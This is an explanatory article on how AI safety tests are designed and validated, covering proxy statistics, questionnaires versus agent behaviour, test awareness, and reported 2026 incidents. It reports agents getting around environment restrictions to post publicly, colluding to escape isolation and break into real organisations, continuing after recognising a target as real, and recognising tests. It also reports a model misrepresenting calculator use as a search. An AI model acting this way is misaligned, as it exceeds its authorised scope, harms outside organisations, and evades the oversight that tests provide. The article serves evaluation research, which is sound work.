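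### Is an R² of 0.25 enough?

An R² just above 0.25 can leave almost three quarters of the variance in uplift unexplained. Knowing the proxy result multiplies the typical prediction error by √(1 − R²), which is 0.87 here, so the error is only 13% smaller. Suppose uplift on a dangerous task averages 3 across models, with a standard deviation of 1. Without a proxy, 95% of models fall between about 1.0 and 5.0. For models with an average proxy score, the range is still 1.3 to 4.7, so the score gives a regulator very little help in judging whether uplift is below 4.

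The appendix to the same paper sets an even lower bar, a correlation of 0.25, which corresponds to an R² of about 0.06 and reduces the error by 3%. The stated reason is that behavioural science accepts such values as a standard for predictive validity, and the appendix cites a statistics textbook by the psychologist Jacob Cohen. The main text offers its R² of 0.25 only as an example and gives no separate reason for it.

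The appeal to behavioural science has some merit, because human performance has many causes and few single measures predict it well. A weak predictor can still be useful for making many decisions at once. For example, an employer who uses a test to choose among thousands of applicants may end up with somewhat better staff on average. But a developer decides whether to release one particular model, and a large error there doesn't average out. Vaccaro and colleagues argue that safety studies should reverse the usual priorities of behavioural science, because overlooking a danger does more harm than a false alarm. They apply this to sample sizes, where they want a 95% chance of detecting the smallest uplift that matters, for instance a factor of five, but not to the choice of proxies, where it would require a much stricter standard.

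An R² of 0.25 is reasonable as a first filter that throws out useless proxies. To support a decision, developers would need several proxies together, which Vaccaro and colleagues suggest as a future extension. If k proxies each have a correlation r with the dangerous task and a correlation c with one another, together they reach

R² = k r² ÷ (1 + (k − 1)c)

Four proxies that each just pass the filter have r = 0.5. Their combined R² is 0.57 if they have little in common (c = 0.25), but only 0.31 if they are nearly interchangeable (c = 0.75). Four written tests about laboratory problems are probably closer to the second case, because none of them involves a novice or any manual work. In that case, adding a small laboratory trial with current models would improve the combined prediction more than adding another written test, even if the trial alone predicted the dangerous task no better than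 that test.

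## Safety tests for AI agents

Cyber ranges and biology tests measure what a model can do. A company that lets an AI agent work on its systems also needs to know what the agent tends to do, which researchers call its *propensity*. For example, an agent may be able to delete a customer database but never do so unless asked. Many safety tests try to measure propensities by asking the underlying language model what it would do in an imagined situation. In one test, the model plays a babysitter and chooses between keeping a child safe and exposing the child to something lethal.

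*Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) argues that a model's answers to questionnaires are poor evidence about the safety of agents built on that model. The babysitter question is easy to criticize, but the argument also applies to much better questionnaires.

### Why an answer differs from an action

An agent consists of a language model and a *scaffold*, the software that feeds the model information, carries out its commands and stores its notes. A questionnaire tests only the model, usually with one short question. To apply the result to an agent, a tester has to assume that the model will act inside a scaffold the way it answered without one.

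Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young give four reasons to doubt this. The first is that the inputs differ. In their example, a model reads in a questionnaire that its developer will replace it tomorrow and that it could secretly copy itself, and then has to say whether it would. An agent in the same position would receive chat messages about lunch, a fire safety policy, a list of files and an email from someone who is looking forward to the new version. None of these would mention a choice, so the agent would have to work out that it is about to be replaced and that it could do something about it.

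The agent also has far more possible actions than a model answering a questionnaire, which usually offers two or three options. With a keyboard and mouse, the agent can in principle do whatever a remote worker can, often through steps that look harmless individually. It gets feedback after each step and adapts. Finally, the scaffold prompts the model to plan and gives it a memory, so something it reads can affect what it does hours later.

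A questionnaire also works only if the model predicts its own behaviour correctly and reports the prediction truthfully. Psychologists have the same problem with people, so they trust an extraversion questionnaire only if people who score high on it behave like extraverts. A questionnaire given to a model also breaks the rule in NIST's white paper that the proxy for an autonomous system must be the same type of autonomous system, because a model that only answers questions isn't acting autonomously.

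### How good the evidence is

The most direct evidence comes from studies that compare how models behave in chat with how they behave as agents. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young cite work in which models usually refused harmful requests in chat, but agents built on the same models often carried them out, even without a jailbreak. In another study, researchers gave a badly behaved model standard safety training based on human ratings. The model then behaved well in chat tests but not in agent tasks, so a developer who had tested it only in chat would have concluded that the training had worked.

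Other findings are less direct evidence. Models often change their answers when someone rewords a question without changing its meaning. If a model answers one wording that it would accept a shutdown and another that it would resist, at least one answer is wrong. Scaffolds can also greatly affect a model's ability. One raised a model's success rate on a number puzzle from about 7% to as much as 74%, but this doesn't show that an agent's conduct differs from the model's answers.

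Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young call their evidence preliminary and the question open. No study seems to have given many models the same questionnaire, observed agents built on them, and correlated the two. Questionnaires could get every rate wrong and still rank the models correctly. Suppose three models' answers imply that they would exceed their instructions in 1%, 2% and 5% of cases, and the agents actually do so in 10%, 20% and 50%. The questionnaire would help a company choose among the three, but it could not show that any of them is safe enough.

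Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young think a well-designed questionnaire may be a valid test of specific, narrow risks in chat if people will use the model only for chat. A questionnaire could also become valid for agents if its designers showed that it measures what they claim. Without that evidence, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young want testers to put agents in realistic situations with real opportunities to misbehave.

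### Trying out a test on a model with a known fault

A realistic test can also miss the behaviour it is meant to detect. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young therefore propose trying each test on *model organisms*, models that researchers have trained to show a particular behaviour. A test of shutdown resistance is worthless if it fails to detect a model trained to resist shutdown. If it detects such models often enough, across different scaffolds and situations, the testers can reject the hypothesis that it misses the behaviour altogether. They can also try the test on models already known to behave well or badly without special training.

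The well-behaved models are essential, because a test that flags every model will catch every model organism. The frequency of the planted behaviour matters too. Suppose researchers train a model that resists shutdown in half of all runs. A test with 100 runs will almost certainly catch it. But if an ordinary model resists in one run in a thousand, the same test has a 90% chance of missing it. Researchers should therefore also train models that show the behaviour less often, to find out how rare it can be before the test misses it.

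Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young acknowledge that this method doesn't cover a model that recognises the test and hides the behaviour. A model organism could be trained to do that as well, but it might hide the behaviour differently from a model that learned to do so without being taught.

### One requirement, from questionnaire to real use

Many companies would want an agent that "stays within its authorised scope". To make this checkable, a company could require that in at least 99.9% of tasks, the agent uses only the systems, accounts and publication channels on a written list, including in tasks it can't finish that way.

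OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a failure of this kind. The company gave a model built for long tasks a public programming challenge and told it to post its results only to Slack, an internal messaging service. The model instead followed the challenge's own instructions, which told participants to submit their results publicly on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Restrictions on its test environment should have stopped it, but it spent an hour looking for a way around them and found one, whereas earlier models had given up when blocked.

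The company could have tested for this in several ways, which differ in what they share with deployment.

| Test | Tools | Length | Permissions | Real consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | None | One answer | Described in a sentence | None |
| Single-turn prompt | Listed, but nothing runs | One proposed action | Described in the prompt | None |
| Simulated workplace | Working copies | Hours, if the testers allow it | Set by the testers | None while the isolation holds |
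| Replayed real use | Imitated from records | Starts from a real task and continues while the imitation is believable | Copied from the real case | None while the isolation holds |
| Monitored real use | Real | Real | Real | Yes, though monitors may limit them |

A questionnaire would ask whether the model would publish results after being told to keep them internal. The conflict is obvious from the question, so answering it is much easier than doing the real task. A "yes" is informative, but a "no" is weak evidence of how an agent would act if it received the conflicting instructions an hour apart.

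A single-turn prompt can hide the conflict in a long document and ask for the next command. This would catch a model that tries to publish immediately, but not one that keeps trying after it meets a barrier. Even without a barrier, the risk of a violation grows with the number of steps. An agent with a 0.1% chance of exceeding its scope at each step meets the 99.9% requirement on a single-turn test, but in tasks with 1,000 independent steps, it will exceed its scope at least once in about 63% of them.

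In a simulated workplace, the agent can encounter the barrier and have time to get around it. Testers have to judge the whole sequence of actions, because OpenAI also saw its model get past a security check through steps that each looked acceptable. They also have to anticipate the situation. OpenAI does not seem to have planned a test in which a public challenge contradicted a private instruction, and it writes that its existing tests had missed the failures it saw in internal use.

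After these failures, OpenAI paused access to the model, built new tests from them and added a monitor that can interrupt a session. It then replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. One of those was a command that would have stopped every process the model had permission to stop, but it timed out. Rating it by its outcome seems too generous, since the same command might not time out next time.

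A replay also doesn't always reproduce the failure, because the model's choices are partly random and the reconstruction is imperfect. If the failure doesn't recur, that may be luck rather than better safeguards, so testers need to run each case repeatedly, both with and without the safeguards. Because OpenAI chose situations that had already gone wrong, the replays can't show how often the agent exceeds its scope in ordinary work. Monitoring the agent in use can show this, but it detects a failure only after it has happened. OpenAI quickly withdrew the GitHub submission, but other participants had already read it and built on it.

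### When a model recognises the test

Even a test with realistic tools, length and permissions may differ from deployment because the model may recognise it as a test. In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reported that the rate at which a model stated that it was being tested rose from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental training run.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured test awareness by asking 12 models to tell records of tests from records of real use. The score, AUROC, is the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen record of real use. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. Scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. Within each of the three commercial model families, the newest model scored highest.

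Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, measured both recognition and stated awareness in OpenAI's GPT-5.2.

| Measure | Alignment tests | Real ChatGPT use |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised as a test when the model is asked | At least 98.9% | 5.38% |
| States during the task that it is in an alignment test | 1.2% to 26.8% | 0.018% |
| Reasons about how someone will check or score its work | 62% to 76% | 0.12% |

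Stated awareness is a lower limit on actual awareness, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that, for all six models examined, a simple classifier could separate test prompts from ordinary ones using the model's internal activity. Li and colleagues treat recognition on request as an upper limit, reasoning that a model that can't recognise a test when asked won't notice one unprompted. This assumes that the model answers honestly, which nobody has tested.

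These limits show how much awareness could distort a scope test. Let m be the share of test runs in which the agent exceeds its scope, and a the share in which it recognises the test. Even if it always behaves when it recognises the test, its rate in the other runs is at most

m ÷ (1 − a)

If m is 0.1%, the limit is 0.14% when a is 26.8%, the highest rate of stated awareness in the table, and 9.1% when a is 98.9%. The same test result could therefore come from an agent that nearly meets the requirement or from one that misses it by a factor of 90, depending on how often the model recognised the test without saying so.

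How much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour is disputed. OpenAI writes that such recognition has already influenced the results of alignment tests. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study this year in which reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were in a test, and another which found that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities. Both findings can be true of different models, so a developer has to check the model it wants to release. This year, an outside evaluator declined to give any assessment of a leading model's alignment because the model so often said it was being tested that the results were unreliable.

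Making tests more realistic helps, but may not be enough. Williams and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 mostly recognised tests by obvious signs such as exam-style questions, which testers can remove. Other signs are harder to hide. Li and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 about tasks from GDPval, which are based on real professional work. The model almost always classed them as practical work when asked about their purpose, but usually classed them as tests when asked where they came from. A scope test also has to give the agent an opportunity to exceed its scope, and an easy opportunity to gain something valuable may look suspicious however realistic its details are.

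### Tests built from real conversations

OpenAI mainly addresses this problem by building tests from real use. Williams and colleagues took ChatGPT conversations from users who allow OpenAI to use their data, removed identifying details, and cut each conversation off after a user message. The new model then wrote the next reply, and an automatic grader checked it for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The researchers used the share of bad replies to forecast how often the model would misbehave after release. The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases.

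They compared awareness by having GPT-5.2 continue conversations from its own deployment. The rates on all three measures in the table above were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use. This was a favourable case, because the earlier replies came from the same model. Li and colleagues found that how test-like a transcript looks depends on which model wrote it, and that regenerating the last few messages doesn't remove the effect. A developer that uses conversations with its own previous model probably has less of this problem than an outside tester who uses conversations with another company's model.

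The forecasts were useful but rough. When the rate of a kind of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between releases, they predicted the direction correctly in 84% of cases. For the kinds of misbehaviour that OpenAI's older tests also covered, the figure was 92%, compared with 54% for the older tests. Across all kinds and three releases, predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This correlation overstates the forecasts' accuracy, because some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others, and any forecast that reflects this will correlate well.

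A harder baseline to beat is the assumption that rates stay the same from one release to the next. For GPT-5.4, the forecasts beat this baseline on only 11 of 20 kinds of misbehaviour and were no better on average. They did better on the kinds whose rates changed substantially, where forecasts matter more, beating the baseline on 8 of 11. The worst forecast was for replies in which the model used its web browser as a calculator but presented this as a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their large errors to differences between the test environment and the real one, which they think engineers can reduce.

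All these accuracy figures are for chat, and the data excluded business customers, Codex (OpenAI's coding agent) and conversations with attached files. An agent is harder to simulate because its next step depends on files, programs and websites that have changed since the original session. The developer can't let an unreleased model act on the live systems either, because the model could cause the damage the test was meant to predict.

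Williams and colleagues instead had a second model simulate the tools' responses, using about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. They gave the simulator the original session, a copy of the code from that time, examples of past responses, and read-only access to network services. A judge, also a language model, saw a real and a simulated continuation and had to pick the real one. It picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these aids and 49.5% of the time when it had all of them, which is close to chance. However, the judge and the simulator were both based on GPT-5.4, and a different model might detect differences that both miss.

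For the scope requirement, these tests share the real mix of tasks and most of the real clutter, but they depend on records of what an earlier model did. The model in the GitHub case went on for an hour after the point where its predecessors had stopped, so their records couldn't have shown how the environment would respond to its later actions. These tests can also miss rare failures. If an agent does something catastrophic once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of a million has about a 10% chance of including it. Designed tests are still necessary for such cases.

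### Agents under test reach real organisations

In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that agents in their cyber security tests had broken into the systems of real organisations. The tests were meant to measure ability, but they unintentionally tested whether the agents would stay within scope.

OpenAI (2026) reported on 21 July that its models had escaped an isolated test environment and gained access to the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The models were looking for the answers to the test. Hugging Face had detected and stopped the intrusion and disclosed it on 16 July, before anyone knew whose agents were responsible.

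OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) later gave a fuller account. The main model was a research prototype that the company never intended to release. Its agents were supposed to work separately, but they exchanged messages through a shared system and helped one another reach the internet. One OpenAI team had noticed some of this activity in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July didn't know what it meant. They repaired the affected system, and testing resumed.

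The design of the test contributed to the agents' behaviour. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 (22%) of the test's 898 tasks, and some of these may have no known solution. These 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another during the incident. Many agents already had the string they needed, but they had read a published description of the test and wrongly concluded that OpenAI's scoring required more. They kept attacking a real company for no gain in score. A test with impossible tasks measures what an agent does when it can't succeed, whether or not its designers intended this, so it should include an acceptable way to give up.

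Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of them, agents had reached the systems of three organisations. These agents didn't have to break out. Their instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner Irregular had left the connection open.

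The three models involved responded differently to signs that their targets were real:

- Claude Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that the system was real but continued, and obtained credentials and access to several hundred rows of a company's data.
- Claude Mythos 5 considered the possibility and rejected it, partly because the computers' clocks showed the year 2026, which it took as proof of a staged environment. Harmful software that it published ran on 15 real systems.
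- An internal research model concluded that its target was real and stopped, though only after it had already broken in.

Anthropic warns against reading much into this order, since the cases weren't a controlled comparison. It regards the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values. That is fair for the open connection, but less so for the four runs in which the model knew and carried on. Mythos 5's mistake also shows that evaluation awareness can do harm in the opposite direction, because a model that wrongly believes it is in a test may do things it would avoid if it knew the consequences were real.

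In both companies' tests, the proxy was harmless only while it stayed isolated. In one respect it was more dangerous than the product, because the testers had switched off safeguards to measure the models' full ability, which left little besides the isolation to protect outsiders. Anthropic writes that the safeguards on its public models would have blocked what happened.

A long record without incidents is weak evidence that the isolation works. Anthropic's six runs with incidents were about one in every 23,500. At that rate, if runs were independent, a trial of 1,000 would have had a 96% chance of showing no incidents. Testers therefore have to check directly whether a connection is closed, and repeat the check whenever the environment or the model changes.

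### What changed in testing

Anthropic stopped all its cyber tests on the day it found the first signs of trouble. It plans to monitor test runs continuously and to check its outside testing partners more rigorously. OpenAI shut down the research prototype and accepted slower research in exchange for stricter controls. It is also strengthening the isolation of its test environments, restricting internet access, and using more computing power to monitor the models' written reasoning. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* lists regular automated security testing among the changes. OpenAI has also announced that it will review how it agrees on scope, internet access and isolation for tests by outside partners. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI safety, published a separate investigation of the models' behaviour at OpenAI.

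These incidents weaken Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young's claim, made in March, that test environments could become much more realistic without becoming significantly more dangerous. They suggested using harmless goals, isolated environments and capture-the-flag exercises. The tests that OpenAI and Anthropic reported on in July used capture-the-flag tasks in environments that were supposed to be isolated. The claim may still be right for an agent that sorts email, but it no longer holds for agents that can find weaknesses in the environments meant to contain them.

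Anthropic thinks its models probably wouldn't have gone onto the internet if the instructions had clearly stated which systems were in scope. A test of hacking ability can easily include this information, because the list of permitted targets isn't part of what the test measures. But a test of whether agents stay in scope has to include vague or contradictory instructions, because real users often give them, as in the GitHub case, and they are a common reason why agents exceed their scope. Testers must therefore rely even more on the isolation.
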